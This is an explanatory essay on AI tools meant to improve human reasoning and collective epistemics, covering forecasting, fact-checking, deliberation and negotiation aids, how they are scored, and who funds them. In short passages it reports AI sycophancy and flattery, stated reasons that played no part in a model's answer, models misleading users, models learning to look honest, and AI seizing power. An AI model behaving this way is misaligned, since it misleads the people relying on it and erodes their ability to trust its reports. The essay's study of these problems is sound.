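# AI tools for human reasoning and collective epistemics: the case made to funders and what the money produced

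## What these tools are and how their quality is judged

AI tools for human reasoning are programs that use AI models to help people weigh evidence, forecast events, deliberate or reach agreements. Some are working products and others are only designs. Since 2024, a small set of nonprofits and funders has urged people outside the AI companies (the firms that train leading general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) to build more of these tools, and has paid some of them to do it. The funders are worried about bad decisions. *Request for Proposals*, a call for grant applications from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, predicts that AI will force many high-stakes choices on governments and companies, often under time pressure, and that the people making them will probably make serious mistakes.

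The tools are meant to improve what is usually called *epistemics*, which is how people or groups form beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. *Collective epistemics* is the same thing for a whole society or institution, including whom people trust and how they correct errors. The research nonprofit Forethought has written most about the idea. Its *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay by Lukas Finnveden, sets a demanding standard, which is that the people or AI systems behind important decisions should hold informed, unbiased beliefs that account for as much of the evidence as is practical.

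### One decision, six kinds of tool

A health ministry might have to decide whether to restrict benchtop DNA synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory print short strands of DNA instead of ordering them from a supplier. Researchers want the machines because they save time, but security officials fear that someone will print pieces of a dangerous virus. The ministry's epistemics, in the narrow sense, are the beliefs its officials form about how many machines are in use, how likely misuse is and what a restriction would do. Its collective epistemics include whether a junior analyst who finds a mistake in the briefing can get the correction to the minister, and whether anyone outside the ministry believes the reasons it publishes.

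The ministry would use a *forecasting aid* early on. Nobody can forecast "how harmful will these machines be?", so the aid first has to break the question into measurable parts, such as the number of machines sold by a certain date or the chance of a reported misuse within five years. The ministry would want two estimates of each chance, one assuming it restricts the machines and one assuming it does not.

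Meanwhile an industry brief states that 60% of university laboratories already depend on the machines. A *fact-checker* searches for sources on that claim, follows them to the sources behind them, and returns a verdict. A *provenance tracer* makes much the same search but returns the claim's history. It might find that the figure goes back to one manufacturer's survey of forty customers, and that the five reports repeating it copied one another. Knowing that the five reports share one source may be more useful to the ministry than the verdict. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a tracer that splits documents into single claims, builds a tree of citations for each, infers unstated links, scores every source, and checks for sources that cite each other in a circle.

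An *argument mapper* separates premises from conclusions in the hundreds of pages that people send to the ministry's consultation. Coefficient Giving calls this tool an "argument analyzer", and its version would also spot inconsistencies and suggest counterarguments. The map might show that both camps accept that misuse is possible but disagree about whether a criminal could easily get the same DNA elsewhere. People in this field call such a point a crux, meaning a disagreement that would most change the overall picture if resolved.

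The last two kinds deal with people more than with documents. A *deliberation tool* gathers the views of researchers, manufacturers, patients and security officials, and looks for where they agree. Some of these tools rank statements by bridging, the approval a statement wins from people who usually disagree. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) calls this "fast facilitation", aimed at decisions that everyone can live with. A *negotiation aid* helps when the ministry wants manufacturers to install screening software and each firm hides its true costs from its rivals. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains that negotiators often miss the best available deal when time is short, when there are many parties, or when they cannot share information openly. A neutral system could use each firm's confidential figures to propose terms without revealing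 those figures.

These categories overlap. One tool on Coefficient Giving's list reads a dispute and proposes bets the two sides could make against each other, combining deliberation with forecasting.

### Model, user and group

When a ministry adopts an AI tool, the claim that it "works" could mean that the model reasons well by itself, that the official using it reasons better, or that the ministry makes better decisions. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

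Suppose a model answers nine questions in ten correctly and an official working alone answers seven. If she accepts the model's answer only when it matches her own, she still gets seven. If she accepts every answer, she gets nine, but she can't tell which one is wrong, and it may be the one that matters most to her decision. To do better than nine, she must know when to defer to the model, and she can't learn that from its accuracy alone. Forethought's 2024 essay therefore treats work on the spread of AI-produced information, and on people's tendency to trust it too little or too much, as separate from work on making models more capable.

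Her phrasing can also affect the answer. A model may answer a neutral question correctly but lean towards the view implied in a leading one. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Coefficient Giving expects market forces to sustain it because users tend to like it when it is mild. The funder also says that a record of accuracy is often not enough to convince decision-makers, so forecasting systems need to give reasons. But a model may give a convincing reason that played no part in producing its answer. One check the funder suggests is to change the factor the model cites and see whether the answer changes.

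The direct way to find out whether a tool helps users reason better is to test them. An evaluator could split sixty officials at random, let half prepare with the tool and half with an ordinary search engine, and then ask them all to answer the same questions unaided. Coefficient Giving listed experiments like this among the work it wanted to fund. Forethought's essay describes a version that serves as a warning. If people answer questions on a topic systematically worse after talking to a model about it, the model may be misleading them.

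A tool's effect on a group also depends on other people's motives. Forethought argues in its essay that societies know less than their technology would allow, partly because political and self-serving incentives distort beliefs. An official who now sees that the industry figure is worthless may still have good career reasons to keep quiet. Shared tools can also lead to shared errors. If twelve members of an advisory committee all consult the same model, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement of twelve people who looked separately. And if only the manufacturers have a good argument mapper, the ministry could end up making worse decisions than before. To address unequal access, Forethought proposes getting strong tools to several key players, such as governments and opposition parties, at about the same time, so that they can check one another.

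Another obstacle is that work done with AI tends to stay with the person who did it. Sourbut and Jacobson complain in *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (2026) that current research assistants and AI-written wikis mostly produce material "tuned to one investigator's context", which colleagues cannot easily combine or extend.

Forethought's proposed reliability tracker would publish a record of how often each public figure's claims held up. It might improve public debate by making speakers more careful, even if few readers reasoned any better. All of these arguments are about mechanisms, though, and none includes an estimate of how much of a model's accuracy is lost before its output reaches a minister.

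### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting has the clearest measure of quality, because the outcomes eventually become known. The *Brier score* is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A lower score is better. Suppose two of the ministry's forecasters, Ines and Karl, each give probabilities for three events in the coming year.

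| Event | Outcome | Ines | Squared gap | Karl | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring country starts licensing the machines | 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| National sales pass 500 machines | 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| A manufacturer leaves the market | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.223** | | **0.047** |

Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25, so Ines has barely improved on a shrug. Karl has done much better.

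Squaring the error makes the Brier score a *proper* scoring rule, one under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. If Karl thinks an event has a 70% chance and says so, his expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If he exaggerates and says 100%, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. On this measure Ines ranks above Karl, reversing the earlier order. She said 70% three times and the event happened twice, or 67% of the time, which is about as close as three questions allow. Karl gave three different probabilities, which differed from the outcomes by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

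The Brier score combines calibration with a second quality, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If forecasts are grouped by stated probability, the score equals the calibration error, minus a credit for telling events apart, plus a term for how uncertain the questions were. The last term is 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.222 for both forecasters, because two events in three happened. Ines scores 0.001 − 0 + 0.222 = 0.223, and Karl scores 0.047 − 0.222 + 0.222 = 0.047. Ines gets no credit because she gave every event the same number, which makes her forecasts almost useless even though they are nearly perfectly calibrated. The table does not show that Karl is badly calibrated. A probability used only once will always miss, since the outcome can only be 0 or 1, and judging calibration fairly takes dozens of forecasts at each level.

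Brier scores also don't measure whether forecasts are useful. Coefficient Giving asks for relevance alongside accuracy, and gives the example of an election forecast in which a candidate's chances move from 45% to 60%, which doesn't help most people decide what to do. The ministry's paired forecasts would be far more useful, but they are harder to score. If the ministry restricts the machines, nobody can observe what would have happened without the restrictions, so half of the forecasts never resolve. Forecasts of catastrophes are also hard to score, because catastrophes are rare and feedback comes late or never. In practice, evaluators score a tool on the questions that do resolve, and users have to assume that its skill carries over to the ones they care about.

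### Judging tools without an answer key

An evaluator can compare an AI fact-checker's verdicts with those of careful human checkers, but this works only when the humans agree. For contested subjects, Forethought suggests letting users name the sources they trust or marking the claim as controversial. Both are honest ways to handle disagreement, but neither produces a single score.

People judge the output of tools that do larger investigations. The *Judging Criteria* for a 2026 contest run by the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) begin with "epistemic uplift", meaning whether an entry helps a thoughtful person reason better about a case. Judges must first check what an off-the-shelf AI research product produces on the same question, and they must run the submitted tool on something they are curious about instead of only reading the write-up. The comparison with an existing product is a sensible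 guard against crediting a tool with what the underlying model would have done anyway. But judges can be wrong about whether a tool helped them, and only a test of what users get right after using it would catch that.

Deliberation tools are even harder to evaluate. A question like "Should the ministry restrict the machines?" has no outcome that can be scored as 1 or 0. Two people can agree on every fact and still weigh research against safety differently. Evaluators therefore measure things that should accompany good deliberation.

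Evaluators can measure understanding by quizzing participants before and after they take part, or by asking each side to state the other's case and letting the other side mark the attempt. They can also measure agreement across camps, which differs from overall popularity. If 80% of 90 researchers and 20% of 10 security officials approve a proposal, its total approval is 74%. A rival proposal that wins 60% of each group has less support overall but a majority in both. Community Notes, the system on X through which users attach corrections to posts, applies this idea by showing a note only if many readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. Evaluators also ask participants to rate the process, for instance whether they felt heard and whether they could accept a result they had voted against.

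All of these measures can improve for bad reasons. Every camp will agree with a statement as empty as "the ministry should act responsibly." Unhappy participants may leave before the final survey. An AI facilitator that flatters people will probably get good ratings. Hardly anyone can measure whether the ministry's eventual decision was better, since that would require comparing it with the decisions of a number of similar ministries that didn't use the tool.

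Researchers can test negotiation aids somewhat more reliably. In a staged negotiation, they can assign each party private costs and benefits, work out the best deal available, and measure how much of its value the parties captured. In 2025, Forethought recommended investing in benchmarks for negotiation tools, arguing that developers tend to improve whatever they can measure.

### The organisations and what their money buys

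Forethought studies how the world should handle the arrival of AI far more capable than people. It began in mid-2024 with money from two wealthy donors, according to *Forethought a new AI macrostrategy group*. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a 2026 budget of between $4.1 million and $5.1 million. Reasoning tools are one of its several interests, which also include AI-enabled coups and the governance of space. Forethought produces arguments and designs more than it gives grants.

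FLF starts new organisations and large projects. It is separate from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI policy and makes grants, but the institute's executive director sits on FLF's board and the two share costs, according to the institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025. The institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* calls them affiliates with a shared mission, and traces the institute's endowment to a 2021 donation from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. FLF's 2022 tax return, summarised in Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation*, shows $25,025,000 in contributions, but the summary does not name the donor or donors.

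Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, is a much larger grant-maker that also funds work well beyond AI. Press coverage, including a report quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, identifies it with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Cosmos Institute makes small grants for AI that strengthens what it calls human autonomy and truth-seeking. It runs its truth-seeking grants with FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. Its *Cosmos Grants* page lists partners but not the institute's own donors.

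Apart from Cosmos, these organisations overlap a good deal. Coefficient Giving has endorsed Forethought and recommends it to donors. Finnveden, whose 2024 essay Forethought published, also gave substantial input to Coefficient Giving's call. Oliver Sourbut of FLF co-wrote *Some tools for collective epistemics* (2026) with Forethought and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Cotton-Barratt also consults for the Future of Life Institute, according to the notes to Forethought's podcast episode *AI for Civilizational Sanity* (2026). If three of these organisations say that the field deserves more money, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

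The funders have spent their money in different ways. A fellowship pays for a person's time, usually before there is a product to assess. FLF's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered twelve weeks, a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000, a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and advice from experts. A request for proposals pays for planned projects. The funder names the subject, applicants submit a plan and a budget, and the funder pays before it knows whether the plan will work. Coefficient Giving expected typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects of six months to two years. Cosmos makes similar but much smaller grants, offering up to $10,000 and 90 days to build a working prototype.

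A prize pays for finished work. FLF set aside about $200,000 for its 2026 contest, in awards of $5,000 to $50,000, and entrants who won nothing went unpaid. This protects the funder from paying for failures, but it favours people who can afford to work unpaid, and a prize alone leaves nobody responsible for maintaining the winning tool. Sourbut and Jacobson planned for this by offering the prospect of further funding, which they thought might be "the real prize" for the strongest entries.

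## Early tools and the first calls, up to March 2025

People were building reasoning tools for several years before the field had a name. One of the earliest groups was Ought, an American nonprofit. *Ought — General Support (2018)* lists a $525,000 grant to Ought in May 2018 from Open Philanthropy, which later renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

### Elicit and the first AI forecasters

For a time Ought worked on forecasting. It wrote Ergo, a software library for combining statistical models with human judgement, and then dropped it. In a question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought explained that the research and reasoning behind many forecasts limited them more than the software did. The team turned to Elicit, a research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts information from them. Byun and Stuhlmüller built Elicit at Ought using large language models like GPT-3, which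 OpenAI had introduced in June 2020. These models could translate or answer questions without special training for either task.

Elicit's design rests on *factored cognition*, splitting a hard question into pieces small enough to check. Ought's example was "Was this a double-blind study?" The system keeps dividing that question until a small model only has to judge whether one paragraph mentions a placebo. The model then returns a confidence level and the phrases it relied on. Ought also regarded this as a safety measure. If a company trains a model only on how much people like its final answers, it can't tell from the ratings whether the model reasons honestly or has learned to look honest. With small steps, people can inspect the reasoning itself. Even so, in the discussion of Ought's *The plan for Elicit*, the team put the rate of misrepresentation at about 10% and called that unacceptable.

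About 10,000 people a month were using Elicit in August 2022, and users told Ought that it saved them an hour or two a week. A year later Elicit reported more than 200,000 researchers a month. By then it was a separate company that had raised $9 million from investors and bought the technology from Ought (Ought, 2023). Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later co-wrote the paper that takes up most of this history, was one of the three board members who approved the sale. The usage figures are good evidence of demand but weak evidence that Elicit's users reached better conclusions. In 2022 Ought had only a loose plan to run something like a randomised trial "at some point".

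Meanwhile, researchers began to ask language models for forecasts. The August 2024 essay from Forethought lists early papers by Halawi and colleagues and by Schoenegger and colleagues, along with the company FutureSearch and a bots-only tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Researchers can test such a system immediately by asking about events that happened after its training data ended. But a good forecaster also needs to read the news, and an article from before the event may contain a later edit that reveals the outcome. Halawi's team let its system read only a few websites with reliable dates, which prevented these leaks but excluded most of the web. According to a later summary by Coefficient Giving, models at the level of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, roughly matched average human forecasters in this period but fell short of the best.

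### Two AI companies try deliberation

OpenAI funded deliberation tools to answer its own question about who should decide how AI systems behave. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for prototypes of a democratic process. Each team had to involve at least 500 people, publish its findings and release its code, but the results would not bind the company.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what the ten winners, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, learned. One team, Collective Dialogues, looked for guidelines that would win support from opposing camps. Every guideline it produced with American participants had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans, even on vaccine information. In each session, however, a few people objected to any restriction on which questions AI assistants could answer, and the majority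 outvoted them. Many teams found that opinions shifted, sometimes from one day to the next, and some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. A company that consulted the public only once, online, could therefore base its rules on the passing views of people who already liked its products. OpenAI said it would form a "Collective Alignment" team to continue the work.

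Google DeepMind ran a much more careful experiment. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system that they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. It works like this:

1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
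2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the system shows the winners to the group.
5. The participants rank these statements for real and write criticisms of the top one. The system then repeats the process to produce a revised version.

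In all, 5,734 people in the UK took part in the experiments. For the main comparison, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one participant in each group as the human mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but they still received stronger endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length.

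The machine's advantage is real, but it was measured against human mediators who weren't professionals. They had some training and the promise of a bonus, but no chance to revise their statements after criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, though no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The evidence that criticism improved the statements is stronger. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply liked whatever came last, the team compared revisions from a machine that had read the criticisms with revisions from one that hadn't, and groups ranked the revisions informed by criticism higher. Groups also ended up less divided than they began, which didn't happen when people just read each other's opinions.

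In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win endorsement, so the machine succeeds largely by predicting what each person will approve. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection from Volpe: Habermas did not think that people should steer deliberation towards consensus, so a machine that optimises for consensus may work against deliberation. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers measured whether people endorsed a statement and whether they moved closer together, and a group can do both while agreeing on something false.

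### The field gets a name

In 2024 two writers gave this scattered work a common purpose. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, called "AI for epistemics" the most interesting startup idea he had come across on a visit to San Francisco that February. *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* (Todd, 2024) argued that someone worried about fast AI progress should build a product that improves as AI improves, so that their ability to help grows with the problem. Todd credited the idea to the researcher Carl Shulman. Lukas Finnveden also credited Shulman for much of Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), published in January.

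One of Finnveden's two main reasons to start early was that people will soon need good advice. Very few people want AI systems to seize power, so if it happens, it will probably be because someone underestimated the risk, and trusted analysis could prevent that mistake. Finnveden argued against relying on better AI to solve such problems later, because nobody knows whether AI will be able to analyse them before it is able to cause them.

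The other reason is path dependence, the tendency of early choices to limit later ones. Finnveden describes three ways it could happen here. First, people might tell their AI assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, and so never meet the argument that would have changed their minds. Second, reputations take years to build, so an institution that wants public trust in ten years should be compiling a track record now. Finnveden's essay does not discuss the risk that a tool launched too early may build a record of mistakes. Third, nobody yet knows which side AI analysis will favour in most political controversies, so opponents could still agree to give it some weight. Once the analysis is out, the losing side has a motive to call the method unreliable.

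By August 2024 Finnveden also expected much of the work that improves AI reasoning in the short run to stop mattering within a couple of years. In the second essay from Forethought, Finnveden argued that some of it would become obsolete because methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human expertise, a pattern known as the "bitter lesson". AI companies would overtake the rest, since they already had strong reasons to build capable general assistants. Finnveden therefore favoured projects such as generating and resolving forecasting questions automatically, which becomes more useful as computing power gets cheaper, and experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth. Finnveden also recommended starting some of this work inside the AI companies, where the strongest models would be.

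### *AI Tools for Existential Security*

*AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, gave the most complete version of the case when Forethought published it on 14 March 2025. They argue that people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of another catastrophe from which humanity could never recover) should speed up the AI applications that would reduce it. They call this a form of *differential AI development*, which means speeding up applications that reduce risk relative to those that create it.

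The paper groups the promising applications into three clusters. Epistemic applications help people foresee dangers and plan for them. They include forecasting, fact-checking and also AI for philosophy, because a society can have its facts right and still make a terrible moral error. Coordination applications help groups reach agreements and keep them. One example is an AI arms inspector that both sides trust not to leak the secrets it sees. Risk-targeted applications each address one danger, by automating AI safety research, protecting powerful models from theft or detecting new pathogens. Only the first two clusters consist of tools for reasoning and agreement, so the paper's conclusions cover much more than AI for epistemics.

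The authors then name four levers that people can use to bring an application forward.

*Data and task evaluation.* Developers need examples of good work and a way to grade attempts. Someone who wants AI to help officials avoid large mistakes could start by collecting known past mistakes. A good benchmark can be even more useful because developers can train against it automatically, much as the Go program AlphaGo improved by playing itself. The paper suggests that a prize for better benchmarks might sometimes achieve more than collecting the data directly.

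Scaffolding is software that organises a finished model's work, for example by giving it search tools or dividing its task into steps. Elicit's method of splitting questions is one example. Post-training is the further training a model gets after its main run. The next generation of models may make work on either obsolete, but the authors think it is worthwhile if the improvement comes during a critical period or helps produce data that lasts.

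*Allocation of compute.* As AI systems take over more research, progress in any area will depend increasingly on how much compute (computing power) it gets. An advocate could persuade an AI company's leaders to reserve some for safety research or forecasting. According to a later article, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, anyone willing to use enough compute will eventually be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly, and the hard part will be getting people to trust the right ones.

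Sometimes the AI is good enough, but other barriers keep people from using it. A government agency might refuse a forecasting aid if using it would reveal the agency's questions to the supplier. In that case, the useful contribution is a privacy system. A clearer interface or a trusted brand could matter just as much.

The paper leaves out learning algorithms and, in most cases, model architectures, because improvements to these usually help every application at once. The levers also differ in who can use them. A small nonprofit can collect data or redesign an interface by itself, but it can only ask an AI company for compute.

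### The timing argument

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that markets will eventually produce most valuable tools, and find it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important one forward by decades. They rest their case on much smaller gains. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General progress in AI makes both protective tools and new dangers possible.
2. The arrival of a particular tool also depends on data, software, compute and willing users, which people can influence.
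3. Markets take time to fill gaps and fill some of them badly. Outsiders might therefore gain only weeks on an obviously profitable tool, but many months or even years on a neglected one.
4. During rapid progress, a few months can separate a fairly harmless AI system from a dangerous one.
5. So a speed-up of a few months can put a protective tool in place before the danger it answers.

In an invented example, a health ministry fears that AI will soon be able to guide an untrained person through misusing a benchtop DNA synthesiser. Screening software could block dangerous requests, but it takes three months to install. A grant lets the developers finish the software three months sooner.

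| | Without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Screening software is ready | Month 13 | Month 10 |
| Most machines have it installed | Month 16 | Month 13 |
| AI can guide an untrained person | Month 14 | Month 14 |
| Result | Two months without protection | Protection one month early |

The grant changes only the software's date, but this closes the dangerous gap completely because the example sets the danger's arrival at month 14. In reality nobody would know that date. Suppose the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time between month 4 and month 28. The grant puts the software ahead of the danger instead of behind it only if the danger arrives between months 13 and 16, a chance of 3/24, or 12.5%. In half of cases the software would have been early enough without the grant. In the remaining 37.5% it comes too late even with the grant, although the ministry still spends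 three fewer months exposed.

A funder doesn't need to know whether the tool will arrive before the danger, but uncertainty about this makes the benefit much smaller. But if AI progress as a whole slows down, both will probably arrive later, so the gap between them may be easier to predict than either date. The PDF version of the Forethought paper adds that the order isn't all that matters, because other systems may have to be built on top of a protective tool, which also takes time.

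Uncertain adoption reduces the benefit further. If there is only a 40% chance that manufacturers will install the software, the 12.5% falls to 5%. If the ministry approves new software once a year, in month 16, finishing three months early gains nothing. For many public institutions, I expect the approval calendar to matter more than the quality of the model, so the fourth lever seems more important than its place at the end of the list suggests.

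The lead also has to last until it is needed. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) discusses this problem at length. A company may have been about to build the same tool, in which case the grant only displaces its work. Automation may make the work trivially easy to repeat a year later. Or new technology may make the tool obsolete, as deep learning did to older translation software. If such effects cut the lead in the example from three months to one, the chance that the grant makes the difference falls from 5% to about 1.7% (40% of 1/24).

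They recommend choosing projects where these effects are weak. Markets may need a year or two to catch up, and some applications offer little commercial reward. Work that depends on human participants or slow biological experiments is harder to automate. Carefully chosen datasets remain useful across generations of models, while scaffolding for one model usually doesn't. They also recommend aiming at the near future, because it is easier to predict.

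A short-lived boost is valuable only if it coincides with a critical period, so whoever funds it must guess when that period will come. A lasting boost needs no such guess, but the paper describes lasting boosts as hard to achieve. Finnveden, by contrast, looked mainly for durable work. Even a 1.7% chance could justify a small grant if the catastrophe were bad enough. But the paper gives no such estimate for any actual tool, so readers have a reason to look for good projects but no way to tell how good a given project is.

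### The 30% recommendation

Forethought's paper nevertheless ends by recommending that "perhaps around 30%" of people in the existential risk field make these applications a focus now, and it suggests that the share could easily pass half once the applications become a big deal. It argues for a large shift on the grounds that the work could direct far more cognitive labour than people can supply, that few people have explored it, and that many can work on it in parallel, whereas people in politics often compete for the same few positions of influence. None of these reasons explains why the share should be 30% rather than 10% or 50%.

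Readers who replied online liked the idea more than the proposed share, which one reader put closer to 5%. This reader expected epistemic and coordination tools to appear mostly by default, because politicians want better predictions and companies want better terms in mergers. The reader thought people in the field should concentrate on automating research into AI safety and governance, where they have the best training data and the judgement to grade a model's output, and leave interface design to contractors.

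One of the paper's authors replied that it is a weak objection to say a market will eventually exist, because the aim is to get the tools somewhat earlier. The author added that whoever is winning the AI race will want safety research too, so by the same reasoning the market should supply that. I think the reply answers the claim that these tools need no help, but it doesn't justify the 30%. If the market will build most of the tools, the number of people worth moving depends on how many months each of them could gain, and neither side had an estimate.

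Another reader worried that the field might flood important subjects with poor AI-written material, or come to depend for its safety on systems that nobody could yet trust.

### Does this work speed up AI in general?

Some people in the field think faster AI progress is itself the main danger, because it leaves less time to make AI safe. They would naturally object to a programme that recruits talented people to build better AI tools. Ought faced this objection in 2022, when a participant in its question session said that a system able to reason through vague, complicated problems was exactly what people feared. Ought answered that the danger lies in having such systems without knowing how to direct them, and that its method of small, checkable steps was meant to provide that direction. The participant was not fully satisfied, because good general reasoning can also help someone plan a weapon.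 Ought conceded that misuse was a concern and said it could monitor and restrict use.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt divide the applications by how close they are to AI research. A negotiation tool, which is far from it, could still hasten AI progress by adding to the excitement and attracting investment, or slow it by drawing talented people away from other AI work, but they expect the net effect to be very small. Automated research is closer, because methods that automate one field may help automate others, including AI development. There they would weigh the time lost to faster AI progress against the benefit of having the application sooner. They also point out that speeding up a helpful tool needs nobody's permission, while slowing a dangerous one usually requires rivals to agree.

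This is a sensible way to set up the comparison, but the hard cases are among the applications that Forethought's paper values most. Automated safety research probably has more in common with ordinary AI research than anything else on the paper's list does. Benchmarks pose a similar problem, because developers who train towards a reasoning benchmark may also improve their models at many other tasks. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote, where it says that the ideal measure would have little spillover into other tasks.

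Finnveden's *Project ideas* also distinguishes between giving a model new abilities and making better use of the ones it already has. Finnveden preferred the second, because a misaligned model could exploit abilities that its developers hadn't noticed. Finding these abilities makes the risk easier to see and lets people use them to supervise other AI systems.

In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that its grants might speed up AI by producing useful training data or by encouraging developers to chase benchmark scores. It judged the net effect more likely to be positive because the sums were fairly modest, the projects dealt with particular tasks rather than fundamental improvements to models, and the tools should make models more transparent and better calibrated. It also designed the call to avoid rewarding agentic or deceptive abilities. However, modest sums can affect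 the tools without affecting AI in general only if hardly anyone else is paying for the tools, so that a few million dollars goes much further there than in the rest of the industry.

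## Why AI companies were expected to leave this work undone

AI companies already have the models, the engineers and the users, so the funders needed some reason to expect them to leave a gap.

In its argument about timing, Forethought assumed that markets would supply most valuable tools fairly soon after they became possible, and that only neglected ones might take many months or years longer. Nobody in the field predicted that companies would never do the work. Forethought's evidence that gaps exist was that money and talent keep flowing into AI, which suggests that many good opportunities remain. That evidence applies equally to AI for accounting, so it doesn't show that reasoning tools are especially neglected.

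Coefficient Giving wrote that it wanted to add something that companies "may not provide by default". FLF, announcing its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, wrote that many people had "not yet had the space to take these prospects seriously", but did not blame any company. In the 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden could imagine leading developers working continuously on forecasting and strategic analysis, but could just as easily imagine them concentrating almost entirely on other tasks, such as technical research. Finnveden added that being able to imagine both might only reflect ignorance.

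Their reasons fit together into one argument, although none of them wrote it out in this form:

1. AI companies improve broad abilities that they can measure and sell.
2. Subtle errors of reasoning cost them few sales, and flattery may even win some.
3. Many of the benefits of better reasoning go to the public or to slow-moving institutions, so no customer pays for them.
4. Outsiders can build tools on models they buy from the companies, and people may trust them as neutral.
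5. The delay before companies get round to the work does real harm.

Coefficient Giving supplied most of the claims about companies' products, and Forethought most of the claims about outsiders and delay.

### What companies can measure

Coefficient Giving expects companies to focus on broadly capable agents (models that carry out real tasks by themselves) and to improve them through repeated attempts at tasks that are easy to measure and clearly worth money. It accepts that this will also help with reasoning. For example, companies will probably add search and teach models to learn unfamiliar jobs as they go. The funder was interested in whatever this process leaves out.

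Developers improve a model by grading its attempts, so it matters how easily those attempts can be measured. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, while a ministry's strategy may take ten years to prove wrong. *AI for AI for Epistemics* credits the quality of coding agents partly to how easily developers can find out what works. Finnveden's essay draws a similar contrast between building technology and understanding the world. Builders usually get faster feedback from experiments, can use more precise mathematical models, can more easily split the work into specialist parts, and worry less about political bias. Finnveden grants exceptions to all of this, but if the pattern holds, a company that sincerely wants its models to be good at strategy could still make them good at code first.

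One reader, commenting on *AI for Epistemics*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, thought this had already happened. The reader complained that AI had advanced rapidly in mathematics and coding but still couldn't be relied on to assess whether a paper from an unfamiliar field reached reasonable conclusions. This is one person's impression. Another reader expected general reasoning to catch up, because models are weakest at monitoring their own thinking and several lines of research aim to fix that.

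Forecasting fits the argument badly, because anyone can score a forecast once the event has happened and plenty of businesses would pay for good ones. *AI for AI for Epistemics* says the appetite for investment in it probably already exists. Coefficient Giving pointed to evidence that accuracy rises with the computing power used in training, and thought the leading models might match superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) before 2030 without special training for the task. Yet it was more confident in its plans for forecasting than for other reasoning tools, and expected to fund more forecasting projects. If neglect were the main test, it should have favoured the other tools. The funder's case is better for the work around a forecast, such as turning a vague worry into questions that somebody can score.

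Better general models make special-purpose tools redundant, in forecasting and elsewhere, which is a problem for anyone building outside the AI companies. A nonprofit might spend a year writing software that makes a model check its sources, only for the next model to do it when asked. Finnveden advised against building things that others will build better.

The reply is that a capable model still has to be made into a product. According to *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published in April 2026, model quality had been the main obstacle two years earlier, but several applications could now be made very useful with existing models and nobody had made them. This is more persuasive than reasoning about incentives because it concerns tools that are missing. But Forethought did not name them, and a tool can be missing because few people want it.

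### Errors that don't lose customers

Coefficient Giving expected companies to reduce gross factual errors unprompted, and expected mature AI research assistants to generally stop inventing academic papers and court cases. Companies have a reason to fix these errors, since a lawyer who cites an invented case will soon find out and blame the product.

The funder expects AI companies to leave subtler errors unfixed because they don't hurt sales, even if they badly damage the model's reasoning. For example, a model might lean towards the view implied in a leading question. It might also rate "a manufacturer leaves the market after a scandal" as more likely than "a manufacturer leaves the market", which is impossible because the second includes every case of the first. Or it might be unable to predict which subjects it is biased on, and so fail to warn users when they should be careful.

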